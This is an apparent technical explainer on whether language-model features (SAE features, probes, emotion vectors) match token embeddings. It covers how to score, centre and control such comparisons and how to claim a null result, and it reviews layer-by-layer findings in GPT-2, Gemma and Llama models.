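# Whether language model features track token embeddings, and what a null result shows

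## Features, token embeddings, and lexical and compositional encoding

A language model represents text as vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers often look for directions among these vectors that correspond to a recognisable property of the text, such as being in Arabic or describing someone who is afraid. They call such a direction a feature. A feature labelled "fear" may be active only at the word "fear" and a few synonyms, or it may respond to the situation that the words describe. One quick check, the embedding correlation test, compares the feature's direction with the vectors that the model stores for words such as "fear" and "afraid". The result is often close to zero. Whether this means that the feature represents a meaning built from context depends on how the model changes a word's vector between the input and the feature's layer.

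### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Before a model processes a sentence such as "She was afraid", a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary typically has 30,000 to 130,000 entries (Guha 2026, *Representational Capacity*). The most widely used method, byte-pair encoding, keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones into pieces (*From Tokens to Words*, 2024). This example assumes that each of the three words is a single token.

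The model then looks up each token's vector, called its token embedding, in a table called the embedding matrix. The model learned these vectors during training, and a token has the same one wherever it occurs, so "afraid" gets the same vector in "She was afraid" and "Don't be afraid". Guha computed the cosine similarity between token embeddings in dozens of open models (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle). In most of the wider models, nearly all pairs have a similarity close to 0. The clearest exceptions are variants of one word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Related words such as "cat" and "dog" are less similar. In a group of mostly smaller models, the average similarity is typically between 0.1 and 0.9, so a given cosine does not mean the same thing in every model.

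Each position in the text has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token embedding. Every layer adds its output to this vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel because layers pass information to one another through it and it does no processing itself.

Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. At the position of "afraid", each head assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, applies a linear function to the vector at each, and writes the weighted sum into the stream at "afraid". This can give the vector at "afraid" the information that the subject is "she". Information cannot move from "afraid" back to "She", because the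 model predicts text from left to right. An MLP layer is a small neural network that works at one position at a time, where it can combine what attention has brought in with what was already there.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score means a more probable next token. At "afraid", the high scores would presumably go to "of" or a full stop, and not necessarily to "afraid" itself. The unembedding is therefore not the inverse of the embedding, despite its name. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers and passes the token embedding straight to the unembedding. The best such a model can do is reproduce which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

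### Tied and untied embeddings

Some models nevertheless use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. In these models, which have tied embeddings, the unembedding matrix is the transpose of the embedding matrix. Untied models have two separate matrices, both learned in training. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2 and Gemma as tied and Llama 3 and OLMo 2 as untied. In the Qwen3 family, the models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters are tied, and those with 8 billion or more are untied.

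In an untied model, every token has an input vector and an output vector, and the two bear little resemblance to each other. In OLMo-1B-0724, Lopardo and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.012 between the two. Even after they fitted the best linear map from one space to the other, the mean rose only to 0.574. So "the embedding of *fear*" is ambiguous unless one specifies the input or output vector.

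A tied model uses one matrix for both input and output, which removes the ambiguity about which matrix holds the token embeddings. But a word's vector in that matrix seems to reflect predicting the word more than representing it as input. When Lopardo and colleagues aligned the tied matrix of OLMo-1B with the matrices of its untied sibling, it was closer to the output matrix (0.719) than to the input matrix (0.525). The two models were trained on different versions of the data, which weakens the comparison somewhat, but GPT-Neo and Pythia show the same order.

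### What counts as a feature

Researchers obtain features in several ways, of which the sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs the most explanation. A model seems to represent far more properties than its vectors have dimensions, so the individual numbers in a vector rarely mean anything alone. An SAE is a second, small network that rebuilds the model's vectors out of a large dictionary of directions and uses only a few of them at a time. For a vector x at one position, and in the form that Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give for the residual stream, written out here for a single feature i, the encoding step is

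zᵢ = σ(x · eᵢ + bᵢ)

and the decoding step is

x̂ = c + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

Here eᵢ is the encoder vector, and its dot product with x measures how much of that direction x contains. The number bᵢ shifts the result up or down, and σ is a function that leaves most features at exactly zero; in the simplest version it replaces every negative value with zero. The result, zᵢ, is the feature's activation. The decoder vector dᵢ is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction x̂ when it is active, and c is a constant vector. Training pushes x̂ towards x. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer, with a training penalty on the total activation to keep few features active. Its main dictionary had 4,096 features for an MLP layer of 512 neurons.

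Earlier work usually identified a feature with its decoder vector alone. Liu and Deng object that a feature reads and writes through separate vectors, and that one may line up with recognisable tokens when the other does not. The result of a comparison with token embeddings can therefore depend on which vector it uses.

A feature may also be the direction of a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) score a prompt as w · x + b, so only the part of x that lies along w affects the score. A simpler method, the difference of means, subtracts the average vector for texts that lack a property from the average for texts that have it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used a variant of this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a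 Large Language Model*. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, averaged the residual stream over each story from its fiftieth token on, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed directions that vary a good deal in emotionally neutral text. This gives one vector per emotion, including one for "afraid", and the activation is the projection of the residual stream onto that vector.

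### Lexical, contextual, compositional

A feature is lexical if its activation at a position depends only on the word there. It is contextual if its activation also depends on other positions. A contextual feature is compositional if its activation depends on how words combine, not only on which words are present. Real features fall along a range from lexical to compositional.

The simplest lexical features respond to a single token. In a small dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found many that each fired on one token, apparently on every instance of it. One of these fired on the token " P" at the start of words that the tokenizer splits, such as "Pattern". *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) treats such features as a separate class.

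When the tokenizer splits a word, the embedding table has no vector for the whole word, so the model has to build one. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites an early example, neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which reached the model as "Libert" and "arian". In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words artificially to trace how Llama 2 7B does this. "Poor" as "po" plus "or" and "error" as "err" plus "or" end in the same token, so whatever distinguishes them at that token must have come from the position before. Over 6,409 pairs of this kind, they copied the output of one early attention layer from a word that the model had reassembled well into the run of a word that it had not. This closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a good representation of the well-reassembled word. The MLP layer then composes the word's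 representation. A lexical feature can therefore need attention. A feature for "Libertarian" still counts as lexical because nothing outside the word affects it, and the "other positions" in the definition are best read as positions outside the word.

A feature can also correspond to a set of related words. Liu and Deng show that a feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B raises the output scores of "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen", among others. A feature that activated on any of those words in the input, regardless of the surrounding sentence, would still be lexical. Its label would probably be "cold", which sounds much more abstract than the feature is.

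The activation of a token-in-context feature depends on the surrounding text as well as the token. Bricken and colleagues were struck by how many of these features they found. One responds mainly to "the" in mathematical prose, and in a larger dictionary more than a hundred features respond primarily to "the", each in different contexts. These categories call for caution, because whether a feature looks lexical can depend on how large a dictionary the researcher chose. The features for " P" that looked purely lexical in the small dictionary split in larger ones into many features for " P" in different contexts.

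Other features summarise which words are nearby and depend little on the current one. Bricken and colleagues describe a feature for DNA sequences, active on long strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The feature is contextual, because the token "CAT" can belong to such a string or to a story about a pet, and only the surrounding tokens show which. To check the feature, they used a score that treats DNA as random draws from four letters and ignores their order. This score, reduced to yes or no, correlated at 0.8 with the feature's activations, so the activations can largely be predicted from which letters are nearby.

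A feature can be contextual without being compositional. A feature for "the" in mathematics, or for DNA, depends on the words at other positions, but not on how those words fit together. A compositional feature's activation should change when the same words are rearranged to mean something else.

The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues come closer to compositional encoding. In early layers, they respond similarly at the emotion word whether it follows "feeling" or "not feeling", but by late layers the response to the negated version has dropped to near zero. A feature with a positive weight for "afraid" and a negative weight for a nearby "not" would behave the same way. Texts in which two people have different emotions are harder to explain this way. When such a text later refers back to the first person, the vector for that person's emotion rises in the later layers and the other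 stays low. Counting the words present cannot easily explain this, because both emotion words are in the context and a count doesn't record which person felt which emotion.

Some features neither detect a word nor represent a combined meaning. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) classifies features that are active on a large share of tokens, and finds some that track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph and others that promote all next tokens with a given first letter. Formatting features are another example. Showing that a feature is not lexical is therefore not enough to show that it is compositional.

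### The "fear" example

A researcher might label a feature "fear" because its strongest activations fall in frightening passages. Three short inputs can help show what it encodes: "She was afraid", "There is nothing to fear", and "She checked the lock a third time". The table gives the behaviour expected for each of four candidate encodings.

| The feature responds to | "She was afraid" | "There is nothing to fear" | "She checked the lock a third time" |
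|---|---|---|---|
| the token "afraid" | active | silent | silent |
| a set of fear words | active | active | silent |
| which words are nearby | active | active | perhaps weakly active |
| whether someone is afraid | active | silent or weak | active |

The first two candidates are lexical and the last is compositional. "She was afraid" doesn't distinguish among them, though lists of top activations are full of such sentences. "There is nothing to fear" distinguishes a feature for a set of fear words, which should respond, from one for the combined meaning, which should not. But a detector for "afraid" alone would also not respond, simply because the word is absent. The lock sentence contains no fear word, and checking a lock is ordinary, so the suggestion of fear comes from the repetition. Even so, "lock" often appears near mentions of burglary, and a feature that sums up nearby words might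 respond a little. The compositional reading therefore needs support from all three results together, and three sentences are too few to establish it.

The position at which a feature activates also helps distinguish lexical from compositional encoding. A fear-word detector should activate at "afraid" or "fear" itself. A compositional feature cannot respond to the repetition in the lock sentence until the model reaches "third", because attention at each position covers only that token and earlier ones.

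Sofroniew and colleagues ran a real experiment much like the lock sentence. A user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, and only the dose varies, either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg. At the digit, early layers show no clear difference between the two versions. In late layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for the dangerous dose, and the difference is sharpest just before the model's reply. Neither version contains a fear word, and the digit 8 is not frightening in itself.

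The difference matters because developers want to use features as monitors. A fear monitor built on a word detector flags "There is nothing to fear" and misses the woman at the lock. Probes for harmful requests have a similar problem. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes to more than 98% accuracy on familiar datasets, but some of them detected almost none of the harmful prompts in a new one. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that many supposed reasoning features similarly depend on a few tokens.

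Some probes detect more than particular words. Tsatsos tested probes on prompts where alarming words appear in both harmful requests and harmless ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and the probes clearly beat classifiers that saw only the text. On a second set of prompts, the advantage was smaller for some models, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

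## How to compare a feature with token embeddings

The embedding correlation test needs only the model's embedding and unembedding matrices and the feature's own vectors. Most versions of it run in seconds and use no text at all. A researcher who wants to run it properly

1. picks a feature and a layer, and decides which of the feature's vectors to test;
2. writes down words for the concept before looking at what the feature responds to;
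3. finds the tokens for each word;
4. subtracts the average embedding from every embedding and computes a score for each word;
5. computes the same score for control words, and for a feature that is known to detect a single word;
6. repeats the comparison at other layers.

### From concept words to tokens

Researchers must choose the word list before looking at the feature's nearest tokens, because a vocabulary is large enough to contain a match for any direction. Someone who has just seen "panic" and "alarm" among the twenty nearest tokens will probably put both on the list. Taking the words from a thesaurus or from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, avoids this problem.

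A word usually has several token embeddings, because tokenizers store "fear" with and without a leading space, and with different capitals, as separate entries. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested in *Learning to Read Out* whether the vectors in Pythia's unembedding matrix separate WordNet's categories, such as nouns for animals. They tried five forms of each word: lower case and capitalised, each with and without a leading space, and all capitals. They kept only forms that were single tokens, and dropped lower-case tokens without a leading space because these are often fragments of longer words.

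The forms of a word should count as one observation because their embeddings are so similar. He and colleagues trained a classifier for each category on some tokens and tested it on others. In 37% of cases, a test token from the category had another form of the same word in the training set. When they kept all forms of a word in the same set, the classifier for nouns of relation, whose 24 tokens came from only 14 words, never rose above chance. The simplest remedy in the embedding test is to average the scores of a word's forms.

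Words that the tokenizer splits, as it may split "apprehension", are harder to handle because they have no embedding of their own. An average of the pieces' embeddings cannot replace the representation that the model builds in its early layers. The safest course is to drop such words and report how many there were. This can leave too few words in some categories. In Pythia, ten of WordNet's 45 categories had fewer than the 20 usable tokens that He and colleagues required, and verbs of emotion had only 12. Dropping split words also biases the list towards common words, which tokenizers tend to keep whole.

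A researcher can recompute a probe or a difference of means at every layer, but each SAE is trained on one layer, so feature 512 in layer 5 is unrelated to feature 512 in layer 6. To compare layers with SAEs, the researcher must either find the best-matching feature in each layer or compare whole populations of features. Testing all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B at the usual 5% threshold would also produce about one false positive on average, so the researcher should correct the threshold for the number of layers.

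### Four scores

Let vₜ be the embedding of token t, and uₜ its vector in the unembedding matrix. As before, eᵢ and dᵢ are the encoder and decoder vectors of feature i. Without a subscript, d is the number of dimensions.

The decoder–embedding score is the cosine

cos(dᵢ, vₜ) = dᵢ · vₜ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖vₜ‖)

where ‖ ‖ stands for a vector's length. It measures whether what the feature writes resembles the vector with which the token enters the model. A probe or a difference of means has only one vector, which takes the place of dᵢ. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* uses this score to search for features that detect one token. A feature qualifies if its best cosine is above 0.2 and the relative drop from its best token to its second-best is among the largest 1% in the layer.

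The encoder–embedding score is

eᵢ · vₜ

and it estimates which input tokens switch the feature on. If the residual stream still contained vₜ unchanged, this is the amount that vₜ would add to x · eᵢ in the SAE's encoding step. Liu and Deng leave it as a dot product, so tokens with longer vectors get larger scores. Dividing by the two lengths gives a cosine, which is easier to compare across features.

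The decoder–unembedding score is

N(dᵢ) · uₜ

where N is the normalisation that the model applies just before the unembedding. It estimates which next tokens the feature promotes. In the model, N acts on the whole residual stream and not on one feature's contribution, so the score is an approximation. A researcher can check it by setting the feature's activation to zero and measuring whether the output scores of the predicted tokens change. Liu and Deng point out that this intervention cannot check the encoder–embedding score, which concerns what activates the feature and not what the feature does once active.

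In a tied model vₜ and uₜ are the same vector, but the three scores can still differ because a feature's encoder and decoder vectors may not be the same. Liu and Deng found an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between encoder and decoder vectors in SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The values were much lower throughout Llama 3.1 8B.

The activation–projection correlation takes in many words at once:

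r = corr(aₜ, eᵢ · vₜ)

Here aₜ is the feature's activation when the model reads token t, and the correlation is taken over all the tokens tested. The decoder vector can replace eᵢ. The correlation measures how well a token's embedding alone predicts how strongly the feature responds to it. The researcher has to run the model on every token to get the activations, usually inside a short template, and the choice of template can change them. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an SAE feature that none of 255,994 tokens activated alone, though 39 of them activated it after the word "Despite". With the tokens alone, every aₜ is zero and the correlation is undefined, so it is better to use the feature's value before the function σ sets it to zero.

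### The chance level

For two random directions in d dimensions, the expected cosine is zero and its standard deviation is 1/√d. To see why, rotate the axes until one of the two vectors, both of length 1, points along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical coordinate has a size of 1/√d. (Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, calls this the expected cosine, but positive and negative values cancel out, and 1/√d is the spread around zero.)

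The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.036 in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, and 0.016 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096. A cosine of 0.05 is therefore unremarkable in GPT-2 small but more than three standard deviations from zero in Llama 3.1 8B.

This holds for a token chosen in advance. The best match in a whole vocabulary of V tokens is much higher, at about

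√(2 ln V / d)

because the cosines nearly follow a normal distribution, and the largest of V normal draws lies roughly √(2 ln V) standard deviations above the mean. For GPT-2 small, with 50,257 tokens, the formula gives 0.17, and for Llama 3.1 8B, with 128,256 tokens, it gives 0.08. It runs slightly high, and the average maximum for GPT-2 small is nearer 0.15. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) derives the limiting distributions of such angles, including the smallest angle in a random set. By this standard, the cutoff of 0.2 for single-token features is only just above chance in GPT-2 small and far above it in Llama 3.1 8B.

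Averaging over a list of concept words reduces the scatter, but by less than one might hope, because words for one concept have similar embeddings. If the average cosine among k words is ρ, the standard deviation of their mean cosine with a random direction is

√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / (kd))

With twelve unrelated words and 768 dimensions, this comes to 0.010. With twelve words whose average cosine is 0.3, it comes to 0.022.

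### Why real embeddings need centring

Token embeddings are anisotropic, meaning that they point in some directions more than others, but all these figures are calculated as if they pointed equally in every direction. Luisto computed the cosines between the token embeddings of GPT-2 small and found a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.054. Random vectors would have given a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.036.

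Most of the cosine similarity that Luisto measured between tokens seems to come from one direction that all the tokens share. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.518 between GPT-2 small's token vectors and their average. Two tokens that shared only this component would have a cosine of 0.518², or 0.268, almost exactly Luisto's figure. Other models differ widely. Among six recent ones in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic.

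A direction shared by the token embeddings can create a false match or hide a real one. Suppose a feature's vector has a cosine of 0.2 with GPT-2 small's average embedding. Its cosine with a typical token will be about 0.2 × 0.518, or 0.10, whatever the token means. If the feature's cosine with the average is −0.2 instead, its cosine with each token drops by about 0.10, which can hide a real match.

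The remedy is to subtract the average embedding v̄ from each vₜ and use cos(dᵢ, vₜ − v̄). Each feature's dot product with the centred embeddings then averages exactly zero over the vocabulary. This centring has to come before any rescaling of the vectors to length 1. *Measuring Affinity* took the dot product of each GPT-2 small token vector with one fixed vector, before and after such rescaling. The two sets of dot products were almost uncorrelated without centring, but strongly correlated with it.

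Some researchers compute the Pearson correlation between the entries of two vectors instead of their cosine. The two measures are equal when each vector's entries average to zero. The correlation does not replace centring, because it subtracts the mean of each vector's own entries and leaves the shared direction in place.

Word frequency causes a further problem. According to *Kronecker Embeddings*, Mu and Viswanath (2018) found that the average vector and the few strongest directions in word embeddings reflect frequency more than meaning. When they removed those directions as well as the average, the embeddings performed better on other tasks. In the embedding correlation test, removing the directions could also remove part of the concept, so the scores are worth reporting both with and without this step. Frequency also affects the length of embeddings. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language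 Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have markedly shorter embeddings than rare ones. A dot product grows with the length of both vectors, so common words can score lower than rare ones for reasons unrelated to meaning.

In deeper layers, a researcher may prefer to compare the feature with token-average activations. Each of these is the mean of one token's activation vectors at that layer over many contexts. They need to be centred separately at each layer. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), the length of their overall average grows from 35 to 379 across the layers of GPT-2, and from 25 to 424 in Gemma 2. In GPT-2's last layer, a typical token lies only 0.3 times that length away from the overall average, so uncentred cosines between two tokens would be around 0.9 even if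 the tokens shared nothing but that average.

### Control words and control features

Real embeddings depart from the theory, so control words give a better estimate of chance than 1/√d does. The researcher draws random words that match the concept words in frequency, length and vector norm, scores them the same way, and repeats the draw many times.

The token matching by He and colleagues is a careful model to follow, although they were testing classifiers and not features. They matched tokens on frequency, number of characters, norm of the centred vector, leading space, special-token status and a coarse class such as lower-case letters or digits. Where no token matched on everything, they relaxed the criteria. They counted frequencies in a separate evaluation text, since exact counts from a model's training data are often hard to get. A token's number in the vocabulary can serve as a rougher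 substitute for frequency, because rarer tokens tend to have higher numbers.

They also shuffled the category labels among tokens with similar properties. The equivalent in the embedding test is to pool the fear words with their matched controls and randomly reassign which ones count as fear words. For the activation–projection correlation, the researcher shuffles the activations among similar tokens. He and colleagues also trained a classifier using only token frequency, length and similar properties. Early in training it predicted some categories well, so researchers can easily mistake a difference in these properties for a difference in meaning.

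The number of random draws limits how small the p-value can be. He et al. used 20 draws per category for each control, so their minimum was 1/21, or about 0.048. Each of their draws required a new classifier, but the embedding test needs only a few more cosines per draw, so 10,000 draws are practical.

Matched random words are unrelated to one another, while fear words are related, so by the formula for a mean cosine, the averages for random lists have a smaller spread. In the example with twelve words, the spread was about half as large. A researcher who compared the fear list only with random lists would therefore find too many matches. Lists for other concepts, such as weather or furniture, have a more realistic spread, as does the fear list itself when the researcher scores it against other features from the same layer. If the score is a dot product, those features should also have vectors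 of similar length. Liu and Deng required decoder norms within 5% of each other when they compared the effects of removing features.

A positive control shows whether the test could have detected a lexical feature at that layer. The natural choice is a single-token feature from the same SAE. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* identifies these features from activations alone. To qualify, a feature's second-strongest activation among its top 20 tokens must be at least 30% below the strongest, at least 60% of those tokens must be forms of one word, and the top token must be a complete word. Choosing the control by its cosine with an embedding would be circular, because that would guarantee the control a high score.

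Such features can be scarce. In GPT-2 small, 364 features meet these criteria, but 91% of them are in the first layer, leaving about 30 across the other eleven. In the SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, almost none do. When there are too few, a researcher can construct a word detector by averaging the model's internal vectors at every occurrence of "table" and subtracting the average at other positions. If this direction also scores near zero against the embedding of "table", the test cannot detect lexical features at that layer, and a low score for the fear feature is not evidence of how that feature is encoded.

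### How to claim a null result

Finding no significant difference between concept words and controls does not show that there is none, because with a short list of words even a large difference may not reach significance. To claim that the difference is negligible, a researcher needs to choose, before the test, the smallest difference that would matter. Statisticians call this the smallest effect of interest (δ below).

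The positive controls help to set δ. If single-word features at the layer score about 0.25, a limit of 0.05 would rule out anything more than a fifth as strong. The limit should also be low enough to rule out features that detect several words. The sum of k orthogonal word vectors of equal length has a cosine of 1/√k with each, which is 0.29 for 12 words and 0.10 for 100. A limit of 0.15 would therefore be too high to rule out a feature that detects 100 words.

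The researcher then computes a confidence interval to account for uncertainty from the choice of words, since another researcher would have written a somewhat different list. The cosines have no measurement error because both vectors are known exactly. To compute the interval, the researcher subtracts the average score of each word's matched controls from that word's score, then finds the mean of these differences and its standard error across words.

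An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects as large as δ. It usually consists of two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the true mean is δ or more and one against the hypothesis that it is −δ or less. Both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ.

The interval can lie within ±δ even when it excludes zero. The effect is then probably real but too small to matter. An interval that contains both zero and δ is inconclusive, and a longer list of words is needed to narrow it. Very short lists are very unlikely to produce an interval that fits within the limits. With 768 dimensions and only three words, the 90% interval typically extends about 0.06 on either side of the mean, so it cannot fit within ±0.05 even when the mean is exactly zero. With twelve words, it extends about 0.02.

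### The "fear" feature in invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. The model has 768 dimensions and untied embeddings, and the feature comes from an SAE at a middle layer. The researcher takes 15 fear words from a thesaurus and drops three that have no single-token form, leaving 12. Another feature at the same layer activates only on "table", and its decoder vector has a cosine of 0.25 with that word's embedding. The researcher sets δ at 0.05 for all three cosines.

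Before centring, the fear feature's decoder vector has a mean cosine of 0.10 with the fear words and 0.09 with the matched control words. The control mean is that high because the decoder vector lies partly along the average embedding, so the 0.10 doesn't establish a match, even though it is nearly three times the chance standard deviation for a single word. After centring, the two means are 0.013 and 0.002. The difference of 0.011 has a standard deviation of 0.035 across the 12 words, giving a standard error of 0.010. The 90% interval runs from −0.007 to 0.029, which is within the equivalence limits, and the equivalence test gives a p-value of about 0.001.

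The researcher then computes the other two scores, also as centred cosines.

| Score (invented numbers) | Fear words minus controls | 90% interval | "table" feature with "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder–embedding | 0.011 | −0.007 to 0.029 | 0.25 |
| Encoder–embedding | 0.024 | 0.004 to 0.044 | 0.31 |
| Decoder–unembedding | 0.092 | 0.070 to 0.114 | 0.22 |

The interval for the encoder–embedding score excludes zero, so the embeddings of fear words probably line up slightly with the feature's encoder direction. The score still counts as a null result because the whole interval is below 0.05. The activation–projection correlation is also small. Over 8,000 common tokens, each placed after "She felt", it is 0.03, with an interval from 0.012 to 0.048. It is statistically significant because there are so many tokens, but the embeddings account for less than 0.1% of the variation in the feature's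 activation.

The decoder–unembedding score is well above the limit. When the feature is active, it raises the output scores of words such as "afraid", which makes the model more likely to produce them. A researcher who computed only the decoder–embedding score might have concluded that the feature has no connection with fear words.

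## What the comparison shows at different depths

Liu and Deng compared SAE features with token vectors across the layers of three models. Seonglae Cho and five colleagues did the same for six models in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*. In both papers, features that match input embeddings are easiest to find in the first few layers. In deeper layers, they become rare in models with untied embeddings. In tied models, they often reappear near the output, where a match may reflect the token a feature predicts rather than the one it detects.

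### Single-word features in GPT-2 small

Cho and colleagues analysed 3.9 million SAE features. They identified single-token features from activations alone, using the criteria described earlier for positive controls. A typical example from GPT-2 small has "triangles", "Triangle" and "triangular" among its most strongly activating tokens. The mean cosine between a feature's decoder vector and the embedding of its top token was 0.67 for single-token features and 0.39 for the others. The higher mean is not circular, because the selection did not use embeddings.

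They add that the cosine falls with depth but give no figures by layer. The two means seem to come from GPT-2 small, where 91% of the single-token features are in layer 0, the first layer. The 0.67 therefore reflects layer 0 almost entirely, and a curve for the later layers would depend on only a few features.

In this set of SAEs, the "layer 0" SAE takes as input the residual stream as it enters the first transformer layer, according to *0-RES-JB*, its entry in Neuronpedia's online library of features. At that point the stream contains only the token embedding and a vector for the position in the text. An SAE that has to rebuild token embeddings from its decoder vectors will almost inevitably learn some decoder vectors that resemble those embeddings.

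Feature directions change sharply from layer 0 to layer 1. Cho and colleagues looked for each layer-0 feature's counterpart in layer 1, and 86.8% had none with a cosine above 0.3. From layer 1 to layer 2, only 16.0% lacked a counterpart. Single-token features kept their directions better than other features did. Their similarity from layer 0 to layer 1 was 10.7 standard deviations above chance, compared with 4.0 for the rest.

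### Why the other features reach 0.39

A cosine of 0.39 is far above chance. A random direction's best match in GPT-2 small's whole vocabulary has a cosine of only about 0.15, so picking each feature's best-matching token cannot explain the figure.

The most likely explanation is that most of the comparison features are lexical too. No attention has taken place at layer 0, so a feature there cannot depend on other words. The comparison features differ from the single-token ones because they respond to several words or to pieces of words. In GPT-2 small, 4,227 features had one dominant token, but that token was a complete word with a leading space for only 364 of them. The selection criteria put the other 3,863 in the comparison group, although many of them presumably detect a single token. A feature that responded equally to seven words with unrelated embeddings would have a cosine of 0.38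 with each embedding.

The direction that all token embeddings share could also raise both means, since Cho and colleagues do not mention centring the embeddings. But their other measurements limit its contribution. The decoder vectors of the comparison features in layer 0 had a mean cosine of 0.022 with one another. If these vectors had an average cosine of m with some common direction, their mean cosine with one another would be at least about m², so m is at most √0.022, or 0.15. A typical token has a cosine of 0.518 with the average embedding, so the shared direction accounts for at most about 0.15 × 0.518, or 0.08, of the 0.39. The same calculation for single-token features, whose mean cosine with one another was 0.103, gives at most 0.17 of the 0.67. Most of both means would therefore remain after centring. This makes sense because an SAE can put what all its inputs share into the constant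 vector c.

The difference between 0.67 and 0.39 thus comes mainly from comparing features for one word with features for several words or word pieces. It doesn't show how well the cosine separates lexical features from contextual ones, because layer 0 has no contextual features to compare.

Cho and colleagues also compared the features' decoder vectors with the unembedding. For 89% of single-token features, the decoder vector had its largest dot product with the unembedding vector of the feature's own top token, compared with 12% of other features. They take the two results together as evidence that single-token features link the embedding and unembedding spaces. However, GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both spaces, so the second result largely repeats the first.

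### Matches deeper in the model

For their experiments on deeper layers, Cho and colleagues used a second detector, the search described earlier, which selects a feature when its cosine with one token's embedding stands out from its cosines with the rest. This partly protects against the shared direction, which raises the cosines of all tokens together.

The requirement also limits the detector to the top 1% of features in each layer, which is about 164 features for the Gemma 2 SAEs in the table and 328 for the Llama SAEs. The counts are therefore most useful as a measure of how many of these candidates have a cosine above the cutoff of 0.2, although the detector also drops a few for other reasons, such as matching a whitespace token.

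| Position in the model | Gemma 2 2B (tied, limit 164) | Gemma 2 9B (tied, limit 164) | Llama 3.1 8B (untied, limit 328) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 82 | 76 | 280 |
| One quarter | 131 | 129 | 53 |
| Halfway | 97 | 53 | 54 |
| Three quarters | 51 | 76 | 39 |
| Last layer | 101 | 141 | 1 |

In layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, all 328 candidates pass. Only 28 pass in layer 10, and no layer from 8 onwards has more than 64, or 0.2% of its features. Counts in the Gemma 2 models peak at 157 in the first few layers, fall to about 50 or fewer, and rise again towards the output. This rise is expected in a tied model, where a feature that promotes a word near the output also matches that word's embedding. Gemma 3 1B fits the pattern less well. With SAEs from GemmaScope, a public collection for the Gemma models, its counts stay between 114 and 150 from layer 5 on.

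The limit of 1% also affects a comparison of SAE designs. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Cho and colleagues found that most designs gave similar shares of single-token features, between 0.92% and 1.00%. They infer that the choice of activation function makes little difference there, and that single-token features mostly come before the model combines words. But these shares are all close to the detector's maximum, so they would look alike even if the true shares differed greatly.

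The largest difference that Cho and colleagues report between SAE families also depends on the detector. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an earlier version of the paper for a 2026 ICLR workshop, reports that single-token features were about 46 times as common in layer 0 of GemmaScope as in LlamaScope, the corresponding collection for Llama. The later paper gives the same ratio for models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Both figures come from a detector that requires a relative drop of 0.30 from a feature's strongest activation to its second-strongest. That drop reaches 0.76 in GemmaScope but only 0.17 in LlamaScope, and Cho and colleagues attribute LlamaScope's low value to a conversion step that alters its activations. The embedding-based detector selects 0.55% of features in Gemma 2 9B and 0.27% in Llama 3.1 8B, a ratio of about two.

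### What happens when the features are removed

A match between vectors matters little if the feature has no effect on the model. Cho and colleagues therefore removed each feature that the second detector had selected, by subtracting its contribution zᵢdᵢ from the residual stream wherever it was active. They compared the resulting change in the output score of the feature's token with the change from removing other features with similar activations. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing the single-token features lowered the score significantly more in 178 of 208 layers. Of the 30 exceptions, 24 were in Gemma 3 1B.

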